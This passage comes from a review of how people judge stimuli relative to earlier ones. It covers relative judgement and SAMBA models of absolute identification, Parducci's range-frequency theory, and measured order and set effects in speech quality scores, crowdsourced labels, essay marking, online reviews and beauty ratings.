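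Stewart suggests that people in the length experiments could compare the lines with other things. In Lacouture's experiment, the response keys were 101 millimetres from the home key, a distance 2 millimetres longer than the ninth line and 13 millimetres shorter than the tenth. In Kent and Lamberts's experiment, people could just make out the edges of the screen. But loudness experiments in soundproof rooms had also shown strong effects at the ends of the range and weak effects of repeats, so extra cues are probably not the whole explanation.

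The revision also doesn't explain the false-feedback result. When the students heard tones 9, 3 and 5 in that order, tone 9 was four steps from tone 5 and tone 3 was only two steps away. The revised rule would never use tone 9 as the reference on these trials, so it can't account for a shift smaller than predicted.

### Sets with uneven steps

With evenly spaced tones, a listener can use a single conversion rate, such as 2 decibels per label, to turn a difference between tones into an answer. Scott Brown, Marley, Dodds and Heathcote argued in 2009 that this fails when the steps are uneven, and that purely relative models therefore can't be a general account of the task. In Lockhead and Hinson's set of 54, 60 and 62 decibels, for example, moving up one label takes 6 decibels from tone 1 but only 2 from tone 2.

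Stewart and Matthews answered with a look-up table. The listener learns what each difference means after each label.

| Last label | Fall of 8 dB | Fall of 6 dB | Fall of 2 dB | No change | Rise of 2 dB | Rise of 6 dB | Rise of 8 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | – | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |

The region for "two" has the same width whichever label came last, so the whole table reduces to one internal scale with a boundary between each pair of adjacent answers and a starting point for each label. The listener begins at the starting point for the last label, moves up or down the scale by the perceived difference, and gives the answer whose region they land in.

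Starting points also solve a problem with the 2005 equation, which adds the difference directly to the last number. If an experimenter labels the tones with words such as "deg" and "rop" instead of numbers, the listener must convert the last word into a place on a scale before adding the difference.

Stewart and Matthews fitted this version to the accuracy data of Brown and colleagues, who had used three stimuli with even steps, a wide lower step or a wide upper step. The typical error was 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the largest was 0.15, compared with 0.059 and 0.12 for SAMBA. The 0.007 difference in typical error is too small to favour SAMBA. The relative model had three adjustable values, and Stewart and Matthews set its starting points to make the listener most accurate, without adjusting them to the data. SAMBA had four adjustable values, and the rest came from earlier work. The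 relative model's main mistake was to predict too much accuracy for the lowest stimulus in both uneven sets.

Brown and colleagues had also written an extended relative model that fits the data, but it links each label to a stimulus magnitude, and both sides agree that this makes it no longer relative. Stewart and Matthews say their version is different because it places a stimulus on the internal scale only by its difference from the last one. People could learn the spacing of the stimuli by comparison alone. Someone who hears a sound labelled "one", then a much louder "two", then a slightly louder "three" already knows a good deal about the spacing.

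Whether the model is still purely relative depends on the definition. The listener takes in only differences but remembers a map of the set for the whole session. The map lacks only the overall loudness of the set, which the last stimulus and its label supply on every trial. The model is purely relative if the term means that people keep no lasting memory of magnitudes, but not if it means that they keep no lasting memory of the set. Guest and colleagues note that one camp describes this knowledge as relative knowledge and the other as long-term memory for the structure of the set.

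### Making the whole set louder

Experimenters can test whether listeners remember absolute loudness by raising or lowering the intensity of every sound by the same ratio. The ratios between sounds stay the same, so a listener who works out each label from the previous label and the change in loudness should carry on as before. A listener who remembers how loud "five" was should lean towards the label each loudness had before the shift.

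Lawrence Ward did this in 1987, extending his earlier work with Lockhead, in which the loudness of the set changed from one day to the next. Besides absolute identification, the two studies covered several other tasks, including some in which people freely assigned numbers to loudness or estimated the ratio of one sound to the sound before it. In every task, including ratio estimation, people's judgements leaned towards the previous day's match between sounds and answers.

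Stewart and colleagues suggested that people have such memories but don't use them. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's result, since a memory that shifts people's answers must play some part in them. Their other defence, that the memories are too vague for identification, is still possible, and Ward himself described the memory as "fuzzy".

How much people rely on this memory also seems to depend on the situation. Lawrence DeCarlo found in the 1990s that people relied on it more when the instructions encouraged them to use a long-term frame of reference, and when there was more time between trials.

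### Asking people for the size of the jump

Guest and colleagues directly tested the central step of the relative model. They used eight lines from 2.4 to 6.8 centimetres long, each 16% longer than the next shortest. They asked 16 people how many steps separated each line from the line shown before it, in either direction. People answered from 0 for a repeat to 7 for the largest jump, and then saw the correct answer.

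When the same line came twice in a row, participants answered correctly only 35% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing among eight keys. When the jump from one line to the next was larger, accuracy was no better than guessing. Answers also took longer as the jumps grew.

The researchers then added each reported jump to the true number of the previous line to see which identifications the jumps implied. These reconstructed answers were much less accurate than those of people who had identified the same set of lines, shown slightly smaller, in a separate experiment. They also showed no bow and, if anything, were slightly more accurate for the middle lines. One reason is that a jump to a middle line is never more than four steps, while a jump to an end line can be as many as seven.

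The other experiment tested the rival idea that people compare each line with remembered examples. Guest and colleagues kept data from 21 people, who identified the lines and also did a matching task, in which all eight lines surrounded a target line and people had to find its match. Both tasks produced a bow in accuracy and speed, and people tended to confuse similar lines. However, the bows differed reliably in shape, and matching was slower and more accurate. Guest and colleagues conclude that identification probably relies on comparisons with stored examples, but caution that a similar pattern of errors doesn't prove the processes are the same.

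The jump task also left out information that the relative model relies on, because people saw the size of the last jump but never the number of the last line. In identification, someone who has just learned that the last line was number 7 knows that a longer line must be number 8. People doing the jump task had no such limit on their answers. Large jumps were also rare. A jump of seven steps should occur on about 3% of trials, or roughly six times in a session, so people had little chance to learn what one looked like. Guest and colleagues add that the comparison in the relative model might be an implicit process that people can't report.

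None of this explains the poor result for repeats, since people can notice that a line's length hasn't changed without knowing its number. That result also contrasts sharply with the pitch data, in which students in the 2005 study correctly named more than 98% of repeated tones from a set of ten. The difference between pitch and length may be real, because Lacouture's data also showed only a small advantage for repeated lines. People may compare successive pitches more easily than successive lengths, which would limit how far either result generalises.

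### Longer pauses between tones

Matthews and Stewart tested whether the influence of earlier tones changes when people wait longer between tones. In their first experiment, 37 people with usable data identified the ten tones of the wide 2005 set in two sessions. The gap between tones was 5 seconds in one session and 10 seconds in the other. People had 3 seconds to answer in both.

If the relative judgement model's traces of earlier differences fade with time, a longer pause should weaken both assimilation and contrast. With a 5-second gap, people showed the usual assimilation and contrast. With a 10-second gap, the assimilation disappeared, as the model predicts, but the contrast with the tone two trials back grew stronger. A second experiment confirmed that longer gaps increase contrast, both with the last tone and with the one before it. Matthews and Stewart, one of whom helped create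 the 2005 model, conclude that neither confusion in memory nor shifting boundaries easily explains this pattern.

SAMBA gives a better account because it treats the last stimulus and the last answer separately. Suppose the last tone was number 5. On some trials, the listener keeps attending to the place on the range where tone 5 fell. If the next tone is higher, the extra activity at that place adds to the total between the lower anchor and the new tone, so the new tone seems higher than it is. If the next tone is lower, the extra activity makes it seem lower than it is. This produces contrast with tone 5, and a longer pause gives the contrast more time to build up. Assimilation comes from the last answer, whose accumulator still has some activity left over when the next trial starts, though this activity decays during the pause.

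Later evidence complicates this explanation. Donkin, Chan and Tran found in 2015 that longer pauses increased contrast but left assimilation unchanged. Guest and colleagues interpreted the 2009 results the same way, although the last tone no longer had a net pull on answers. Both can be true if the last answer's pull stays constant while contrast with the last tone grows until it cancels that pull. SAMBA's decaying-activity account of assimilation would then be wrong. Donkin and colleagues proposed that people instead adjust how much evidence each answer needs, which makes answers near the last one easier to give. They would have to do this faster than decision models usually assume, probably before the next decision begins.

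Donkin and colleagues also found that the length of the pause mattered when it differed between blocks of trials, but not when it changed from trial to trial. If the memory trace simply faded over time, the length should have mattered in both cases. The result suggests that people do the task differently when they expect long pauses, which would be consistent with DeCarlo's finding that longer pauses increase reliance on long-term memory.

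Accuracy in the 2009 experiment hardly changed, at 54.0% with the 5-second gap and 52.7% with the 10-second gap. This is also hard to explain if listeners judge only from the last tone, because memory for pitch fades over seconds. The relative model could still explain the result if the memory loss is small compared with steps of 12%, or if mapping noise causes most of the errors.

### How much of the judgement is relative

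Together, the tests count strongly against the pure version of either theory. A false label affects a listener's next answer, which would not happen if the listener relied on fixed standards. Listeners' answers also lean towards the previous day's loudness levels, so they must remember more than the last tone. Researchers still disagree about how often people use the last stimulus and what else they remember.

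There are two rough estimates of how often people use the previous item as an anchor. Fitting SAMBA to Lacouture's line lengths required assuming that they did so on 62.5% of trials. Guest and colleagues think this is far too high, given how poorly people judged jumps. In the false-feedback experiment, the shift was also a little under two thirds of what full reliance on the last label would produce. The two numbers come from different models, tasks and materials, so their agreement may be a coincidence. The share probably also varies with the material, the pauses and the instructions.

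The tests give less evidence about what else people remember, which could be an example of every stimulus, the two ends of the range, or a map built from differences with a vague sense of where the map sits. Work since 2018 has not settled this question. The response-time experiments of Guest and colleagues favour stored examples, while Laming's loudness data favour relative judgement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested their theory of stored comparisons by fitting it to existing data.

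A sharper test would be to shift every tone in a set by the same ratio mid-session, without telling the listener. If listeners remember only a map of differences, they should adjust as soon as they are told one correct label after the change. If they remember examples or end anchors, their answers should be biased towards the old labels for some trials afterwards, and the number of those trials would indicate how long the memory lasts.

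## From identification to ratings without right answers

Raters get no feedback, unlike the listeners in nearly all the experiments described so far. They also usually don't know how many recordings they will hear or how good the best one will be. The recordings differ in many ways, while the tones in an identification set differ only in pitch. Raters have listened to speech all their lives, so they arrive with some idea of what deserves a 5. Each of these differences could stop the relative judgement model from applying to ratings.

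### Starting from one's own last answer

Without feedback, the model has no correct label to add the perceived difference to. Stewart and colleagues assume that people then use their own last answer as the best available guess:

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + Cₙ/λ + ρσZ

This is the 2005 equation with the last response, Rₙ₋₁, in place of the last feedback. Suppose a listener hears tones 4, 7 and 5, calls the first one "five", and then judges both steps between tones perfectly. The listener's next answers are "eight" and "six", each one too high. With feedback, the listener would have learned that the first tone was 4 and then answered "seven" and "five".

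An error of this kind lasts until another error cancels it or the listener's next answer would go past the end of the scale. A listener who is one place too high calls tone 9 "ten". If tone 10 follows, the listener can only say "ten" again, and the next judgement starts from the right number.

The model also predicts a different influence from older tones. If λ is 1, adding up all the steps since the start of the session cancels most of the rises and falls and leaves

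Rₙ = constant + Sₙ + α₁Sₙ₋₁ + α₂Sₙ₋₂ + α₃Sₙ₋₃ + … + accumulated noise

Every weight is now positive, so answers lean towards older tones as well as the last one. With feedback, the same traces of earlier differences produce contrast with the older tones. This calculation leaves out the spread boundaries and the ends of the scale. Both pull answers back towards the middle and could cancel much of the assimilation.

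Stewart and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials with ten tones, using the parameter values that best fit the 2005 student data. Feedback alternated between 20 trials on and 20 trials off. The table shows how many bits of information each source provides about the current response, beyond what the rows above it provide.

| Source | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current tone | 1.229 | 0.729 |
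| Previous tone | 0.158 | 0.025 |
| Previous response | 0.054 | 0.821 |

Without feedback, the simulated listener's last answer predicts its next answer better than the tone being judged does. Its answers also shift toward older tones (assimilation) instead of away from them (contrast).

People's answers change in the same direction as the simulation's when feedback is removed. The simulation copied the design of a 1995 experiment by Mori and Ward, in which answers without feedback depended more on the previous response and less on the previous stimulus. Mori and Ward kept accuracy equal in the two conditions, so the change didn't come from the task getting harder. The simulation did not equalise accuracy, so only the direction of the change is comparable. Mori (1991), in *Dynamic information model of identification performance*, had found the same pattern in seven experiments that included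 pitch, brightness and visual position. A 1984 review by Gregory Lockhead reached similar conclusions about responses, and also reported assimilation to older stimuli when people get no feedback.

An experiment in *Sequential Effects and Memory in Category Judgments* (Ward and Lockhead, 1970) allows a rough check on the size of the loss. Three people identified ten loudness levels, 1 decibel apart, with feedback, and three others did so without it. Those with feedback transmitted 1.27 bits and were right 36.1% of the time, compared with 0.95 bits and 27.1% for those without. People without feedback therefore transmitted 25% less information, while the simulated listener lost 41%. The gap may mean little, because the experiment used so few people and a different quality of sound, but we would expect it if people could rely on something steadier than their last answer.

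The order effects in that experiment only partly fit the model. Without feedback, answers leaned towards the tone two trials back, as predicted. The tone three trials back had almost no effect, and tones further back produced contrast. The pull of the spread boundaries towards the middle might explain the return to contrast.

### When raters don't know the set

People in an identification task know which answers are possible, while raters know the numbers on the scale but not the set of items. Lockhead (1988), in *Categorizing Sounds*, shows how much this matters. Four people judged the loudness of six tones, 4 decibels apart, by magnitude estimation, choosing any numbers they liked. Two others identified the same tones almost perfectly, but the magnitude estimates varied widely. When asked afterwards, the four estimated that they had heard 80 to 100 different tones.

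Lockhead's explanation is that each tone seems to shift towards the one before it, so the same tone sounds slightly different each time. In identification, people correct for this by choosing the nearest of the six possible answers. People who don't know the set have no reason to correct for it, so they report every shift as a real difference. A five-point scale hides some of this variation because it has so few answers, but raters can't learn from it which items are the same.

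In a second experiment, two people each gave 2,000 estimates for 30 loudness levels. One of them heard the softest tone 87 times and gave it values from 5 to 50. Successive estimates had a strong positive correlation when the tones were similar and a negative one when the tones were very different. Lockhead suggests that when the loudness changes a lot, people notice that their numbers have bunched together and then spread them too far apart. Both patterns largely disappeared when Lockhead gave people a "correct" number, calculated from their earlier estimates, as feedback. The freely chosen numbers therefore depended on the last answer, as the model without feedback predicts, but it has no process for noticing bunched answers and spreading them out.

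It is less clear which way the last item will push a rating. In 1970, Ward and Lockhead surveyed older experiments and found that answers leaned towards the last stimulus (assimilation) when people had a defined set of labels, and away from it (contrast) when people had to work out their own use of the scale. In Long's 1937 study of loudness, answers showed assimilation in a pilot where people knew the exact range of the tones, and contrast in the main experiment, where Long withheld it. By this rule, ratings would show contrast. But Lockhead later reported assimilation in every published set of magnitude estimates that anyone had checked, and those tasks have no defined labels either. So the rule is doubtful, and only measurements on real ratings can settle the direction.

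### Items that differ in many ways

The 2005 model starts from the ratio between two physical magnitudes, such as two frequencies. Two photographs have no such ratio. If one is blurred and the other badly lit, a rater has to decide how much each fault matters before saying which is better, let alone by how much. The model could start from a perceived difference in overall quality instead. But if the rater gets that difference by first judging each photograph's quality, the comparison rests on two absolute judgements, which the model was meant to avoid.

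People also find it hard to judge one quality while others vary. Lockhead asked six people to sort tones into quiet (79 decibels) and loud (81 decibels) and to ignore pitch. They took about 100 milliseconds longer when the tones also varied by 15 Hz in frequency, and 246 milliseconds longer when they varied by 500 Hz. Lockhead concludes that people first process the whole sound and then pick out its loudness. On this view, people compare whole objects rather than single qualities, which matters for photographs but not for tones that vary only in pitch.

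Varying the items could weaken the influence of the previous one, as switching between tones and hisses did for Stewart and Chater. They found the same effect when people heard both kinds of sound on each trial and said which was louder. A rater who hears a cello after a news broadcast may likewise make little use of the broadcast when rating the cello.

But variety doesn't remove order effects. Lockhead also asked people to name the loudness level of ten tones that differed in both loudness and pitch. The average answer to a middle tone shifted by as much as three places out of ten, depending on the tone before it. Lockhead had deliberately made these tones hard to tell apart, so three places is probably close to the largest shift to expect. Similarly, in Mori's experiments, answers depended more on earlier trials when the stimuli conveyed less information. If this carries over to ratings,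 order should matter most where quality is hard to judge.

### Standards from outside the session

A purely relative rater would have no standard except the last item. Ward and Lockhead's day-to-day changes in loudness give a rough measure of how far real listeners are from this. On four days they secretly moved all ten levels up or down by 5 decibels, which is five places on the scale. Listeners with a completely fixed scale would have called the lower half of a louder set "six" to "ten" and everything above it "ten", so their average answer would have risen by 3.5 places. Purely relative listeners would not have changed their answers.

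Without feedback, listeners' average answer moved in the direction of the shift each time, by 0.16 to 0.72 places. The mean movement was 0.50 places, a seventh of what a fixed scale would produce. With feedback, it was about half as large, at 0.27 places. So even without correct labels, listeners mostly adjusted their scale to the day's tones.

Raters of speech or photographs probably rely more on lasting standards than these listeners did. Rating scales often have labels, such as "bad" and "excellent", that mean something to raters before the session begins. The listeners had no strong views about what a "seven" sounds like among ten pure tones, and they knew that the ten answers were meant to cover ten levels.

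### Parducci's range-frequency theory

The relative judgement model describes the effect of the last few items. In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory about the effect of the whole set, in which people compromise between two ways of using a scale. The range principle is to divide the span from the lowest item to the highest into equal parts, one for each category. The frequency principle is to use every category equally often, so an item's rating depends on how many items rank below it.

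For an item with value S that ranks k-th from the bottom among N items, the two principles give

range value = (S − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

frequency value = (k − 1) / (N − 1)

Both run from 0 to 1. On a scale of 1 to 5, the rating is

rating = 1 + 4 × [w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value]

where w is the weight on the range principle. Take an item of value 6 in two sets that both run from 2 to 10, with w at 0.5.

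| Set | Range value of 6 | Frequency value of 6 | Rating of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3.6 |

The item and the extremes are the same in both sets, but in the second set most of the other items are worse, so the rating rises by 0.6. The rating also depends on the extremes. If the top item in the first set were 14 instead of 10, the 6 would be rated 2.7.

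This agrees with Petrov and Anderson's dot-distance experiments, in which people who got no feedback gave answers that leaned away from the crowded end of the scale. Their ANCHOR model was also fitted to category ratings. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* cites findings that the mix of values also affects how people judge prices, body sizes and experiences. The paper also tested people's memory for values, and those results better fit a rival theory in which comparisons between neighbouring items distort the remembered values themselves, not just the use of the scale.

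In range-frequency theory, an item's frequency value is the share of the other items that it beats, which is the same score that Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculate from stored comparisons. The rater doesn't need to remember any magnitudes for this part, but the range part requires some record of how far apart the items are.

The theory doesn't specify which items count as the set. If a session contains only the items 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the 6 is the best and is rated 5. But a rater who also remembers a 10 from elsewhere is in effect using the second set in the table, and rates the same item 3.6. Standards from outside the session can therefore be modelled as extra items in the set.

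### Telling the accounts apart

The table sets out what each kind of judgement would mean for ratings.

| Change to the task | Purely absolute, with fixed standards | Purely relative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items in a different order | Ratings stay the same | Ratings change, and errors carry forward | Ratings change, and errors fade |
| Every item worse by the same amount | Ratings fall by the full amount | Ratings stay the same | Ratings fall by part of it |
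| Same item among mostly worse ones | Rating stays the same | Rating can rise | Rating can rise, but less |

Errors fade more slowly the more weight a rater gives the last rating. Suppose a rater bases 60% of each judgement on the last rating, close to the two estimates from identification experiments, and the rest on a stable standard. A rating that is one point too high then raises the next one by 0.6, the one after by 0.36 and the third by 0.22. A purely relative rater would pass on the full point each time, until a rating would have gone past the end of the scale.

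The purely absolute account is the easiest to test. If raters get the items in random order and the previous item still predicts the current rating, their standards are not fixed. The purely relative account fails if ratings move at all when every item gets worse by the same amount, as answers did in Ward and Lockhead's experiment. Researchers can test this with real material, for example by adding the same level of noise to every recording in a session.

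Mixed accounts are much harder to tell apart. Treisman and Williams's *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies* sets out the theory behind Treisman's model of moving boundaries, in which a long-term process decides where each boundary starts. A rater with such boundaries never compares two items, yet the ratings would lean towards the previous item and change with the set. The set effect can't separate this theory from Parducci's either. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people sorted colours differently depending on how often blue ones appeared, and both theories could predict the size of the shift and how it developed over time.

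Researchers also have to separate the influence of the last item from that of the last rating, since good items usually get good ratings. In category learning, where people get feedback, Jones, Love and Maddox solved a similar problem by letting every stimulus belong to any category with some probability. They could then hold the last stimulus constant and vary its label. Rating studies have no labels to vary, but researchers can show a rater the same item many times and compare the next ratings after the rater gives it a 3 with those after the rater gives it a 4.

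If the next rating is higher after the 4, the rater may have used the last rating as a reference for the new item. A few minutes of generous mood could also raise both ratings without any comparison. A generous mood should affect all items alike, whereas a comparison should link the two ratings most closely when the items are similar, as in Lockhead's loudness data.

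## Context effects measured in rating data

A rating can depend on the range and mix of items in the whole session (a set effect) or on the items the rater saw just before (an order effect). Researchers have looked for both in speech tests, crowdsourced labels, exam marks, online reviews and ratings of photographs. The largest set effects in speech tests exceed one point on a five-point scale. Order effects are usually much smaller, and some studies found none.

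### Speech ratings among better competitors

In a large speech test, 304 listeners rated the quality of 187 speech systems from 1 to 5. The systems covered more than a decade of progress in synthetic speech, and some were recordings of natural voices. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, ranked the systems by their scores and ran four new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems respectively. They reused the original recordings, and each listener rated about 180 of them, regardless of how many systems the test included.

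The systems that ranked lowest in each new test had the largest falls in mean opinion score (MOS). The table gives the largest fall for any system. For the top 11 systems, which were in every test, it also gives how many of the 55 possible pairs differed reliably and how closely the new scores correlated with the original ones.

| Systems in the test | Largest fall in MOS | Reliable differences among the top 11 | Correlation with original scores |
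|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.85 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.42 |

In the original test, nobody gave a recording from the top 11 systems a 1. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, although five of the 11 were natural speech. They still chose high scores more often than low ones, and the best systems kept their scores or gained at most 0.15 points. So the listeners adjusted their use of the scale to the set but also kept some sense of what good speech sounds like.

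Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the 187-system test with their new listeners, who were all native English speakers, so part of the change could come from the listeners. However, a harsher group would have marked down every system, and the best systems' scores did not fall. Comparing the two smallest tests also avoids relying on the original listeners. The same system, with the same recordings, came last in both. It scored 0.89 points below its original score among 23 systems and 1.28 points below it among 11, a further drop of 0.39 points.

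The falling correlations are less alarming than they look, because the original test found only two reliable differences among the top 11 systems, and its ranking of them was therefore mostly chance. Both differences also appeared in the new tests. The original test covered a wide range of quality, which compressed the good systems' ratings at the top of the scale, and the narrower range in the new tests spread them out.

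Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a repeat of a 2013 speech competition. When researchers rated three of the old systems alongside four modern ones, the old systems kept their order but their scores dropped a full point. The published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those three tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the fall doesn't measure the set effect, but better competitors would also lower the scores.

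Reference recordings reduce the problem but do not remove it. In one standard type of test, listeners hear several systems together with a high-quality reference and one or more deliberately poor recordings. Cooper and Yamagishi report that Zieliński, Rumsey and Bech found that scores in such a test changed with the mix of good and bad samples, even when the reference recordings stayed the same.

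### The same circles after small or large ones

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) varied the mix of items in a simpler task. Fifty online workers saw ten circles, one at a time, and judged which tenth of the whole set each circle belonged to by size. Half the workers saw the five smallest circles and then the five largest. The other half saw the five largest circles twice, in random orders. The last five circles were the same for both groups, but their average rating was 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones.

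This effect is large, but the workers were told to adjust their scores in this way. For the first group, the correct answers for the large circles ran from 6 to 10 and averaged 8. The second group saw only large circles, so its correct average was 5.5. The correct averages differed by 2.5 places, and the workers' scores differed by 2.2. The experiment shows that people can adjust a scale within ten items, but not how far they do so without being told to.

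Another of their experiments shows that presentation order can reverse the scores of two items. Fifty workers saw five circles in the order smallest, third, fourth, largest, second smallest. At the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that implied the opposite. They had no earlier circle to compare the first one with, while the last one came after three larger circles.

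### Crowdsourced labels

For text, the clearest measurements of order effects come from Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. They reanalysed existing data sets by fitting the equation

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂G + error

where Yₜ is a worker's label or score for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is the one the worker gave just before, and G is the best available estimate of the right answer. If the previous answer has no influence, β₁ is zero. A positive value means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast or a feeling that the same answer shouldn't come up again.

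In one data set, workers scored machine translations on a 100-point sliding scale. For workers who passed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.030, so a score one standard deviation higher on one sentence raised the next score by 3% of a standard deviation. For workers who failed the checks, β₁ was 0.192. Among those who passed, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on a way of using the scale.

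The figure of 0.030 is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues set G to the average score of at least 15 good workers, all of whom had seen the sentences in the same order. If a poor sentence lowered everyone's score for the next one, G would already include that error, and the equation would count it as part of the translation's quality.

Yes-or-no tasks showed the opposite tendency. When reliable workers judged which of two events happened first, β₁ was −0.567, which means that a "yes" on one item cut the odds of a "yes" on the next by 43%. A worker who would otherwise have said "yes" half the time would say it 36% of the time after a "yes". When reliable workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the reduction in odds was 16%.

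Ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. None of the six emotions showed a reliable link between successive ratings, and among the better workers β₁ was −0.01 for all the scales combined. The six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion may have broken the link, but the data set was also small.

An item's position in a session can also matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels that 908 people had given to 3,000 tweets, in batches of 50. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. But all 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so a few more offensive tweets near the start would have produced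 the same decline. The statistical tests also overstate how certain the effect is, because they treated the 44,550 labels as independent although only 3,000 tweets had been placed in order.

More recent evidence is anecdotal. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that came after several highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect may explain some of their disagreements, but the paper doesn't measure it. The paper also cites Mathur and colleagues for order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, but that was the one task in which Mathur and colleagues found no order effects among the better workers.

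### Exam essays

Marking an exam is like rating for a data set, except that the markers are trained and the scores matter more. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) studied 67,500 English essays from a 2011 college entrance exam in China. A computer distributed the essays at random among 88 markers, who scored them out of 20. At least two markers scored each essay.

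Zhao and colleagues predicted each score from the share of the marker's previous nine scores that were high (16 or more), controlling for the student's results elsewhere in the exam and the marker's overall strictness. Essays scored 1.79 points higher after nine high scores than after none, but nine in a row happened in only 0.2% of cases. In a more typical comparison, essays scored 0.59 points higher (13% of a standard deviation) after four high scores out of nine than after one.

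The estimated gain after nine high scores varied between markers from 0.06 to 4.5 points, and seven of the 88 markers showed no detectable effect. The gain was smaller for experienced markers and larger for those who often disagreed with their colleagues. In the translation study, unreliable workers also showed a larger effect.

Earlier experiments on essay marking, in which inexperienced markers scored an average essay after a run of good or bad ones, had mostly found contrast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that professionals who mark similar essays quickly for days fall into a routine that favours assimilation. Random distribution makes it unlikely that good essays came in runs, but it can't show whether markers compared each essay with earlier ones or went through lenient and strict periods, because a lenient period would raise both the current score and the nine before it.

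### Online reviews

Nobody assigns customers to restaurants at random, so real changes in quality are much harder to rule out in reviews. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, analysed 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television. They compared each star rating with the average of the same person's other ratings and tested whether the previous rating predicted the difference.

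On both sites, an extra star on the previous review was associated with about 0.16 fewer stars on the next one. The association weakened steadily for reviews further back and almost disappeared by the seventh. Even the previous review explained no more than about 3% of the variation.

Vinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose more carefully after a terrible meal and so have a better one the next time. The pattern would then reflect better restaurants rather than biased ratings.

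Their measure is also biased towards contrast, because the average of a person's other ratings includes the previous one. A high previous rating raises that average and makes the current rating look low. For someone with five reviews, the previous rating makes up a quarter of the average, so each extra star on it lowers the difference between the current rating and the average by a quarter of a star, even if the ratings are unrelated. Yelp reviewers in the data had written four reviews each on average. Prolific reviewers supplied many of the reviews and are less affected, but the distortion could still account for a good part of the 0.16. It would also shrink for ratings further back, because only people with many reviews have a rating seven reviews back.

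Vinson and colleagues found no link when they shuffled the reviews. But shuffling ratings within each person would have preserved the arithmetical distortion, so finding no link suggests that their check didn't reproduce it.

Reviews of the same business by different people showed the opposite pattern. *Finding the traces of behavioral and cognitive processes in big data* reports that reviews written within days of each other tended to be similar. Reviewers may have read the latest reviews before writing their own, but a temporary drop in quality, such as a bad week in a restaurant's kitchen, would also make their reviews similar.

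### Similar pictures and varied pictures

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from the order of the pictures. People rated 75 pictures in a random order, then rated them twice more, once in the same order and once in a new one. If neighbouring pictures affect a rating, it should change more in the new order than in the repeated one.

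Pombo and colleagues tried this with photographs of many different subjects, sunsets, and pictures from a single fashion shoot. They also asked people to judge how squashed an ellipse was. Each experiment had 35 to 51 participants after exclusions, and the scale ran from 1 to 7. The pull in the last column is how much a rating rises for each extra point given to the previous picture.

| Material | Typical change, same order | Typical change, new order | Pull towards the last rating |
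|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.02 (not reliable) |
| Sunsets | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| One fashion shoot | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Ellipses | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.22 |

The "typical change" is a standard deviation, so its square is the variance. In the new order, about 20% of the variance in the changes came from order for the ellipses and 11% for the fashion shoot. The estimate for the varied photographs was about 5%, but the data were compatible with both zero and 11%. The pull towards the last rating is better evidence that order mattered less for those photographs, because it was close to zero and estimated fairly precisely.

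The pattern agrees with the loudness experiments in which switching between hisses and tones weakened the influence of the previous sound. It also suggests that order effects should be small when a rating session contains unrelated photographs and larger when it contains many processed versions of the same photograph, which is closer to the fashion shoot.

Repeated ratings of the same picture also varied more when people had more pictures to rate. With a single picture, the estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points after Pombo and colleagues allowed for people's memory of their earlier answers. It was 0.73 with nine pictures and 0.99 with 75. Larger sets meant longer gaps between ratings of the same picture, so the delay may be responsible instead of the number of pictures.

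### Habit, perception or a generous mood

A rating can be biased towards the previous one because the rater repeats a number or a hand movement, because the item looks or sounds different after the one before it, or because the rater is in a generous mood. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, tried to separate such causes. In their main experiment, 25 women rated the attractiveness of 80 male faces from 1 to 8, twice each. Another group's earlier ratings gave each face a standard value. Huang and colleagues predicted each rating from the face's standard value, the previous rating and the previous face's standard value.

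Huang and colleagues found that each extra point on the previous face's rating raised the next rating by 0.21. With the previous rating held constant, each extra point in the previous face's standard value lowered the next rating by 0.23. They conclude that one process pulls a rating toward the previous rating and another pushes it away from the previous face. Results for ringtones were similar.

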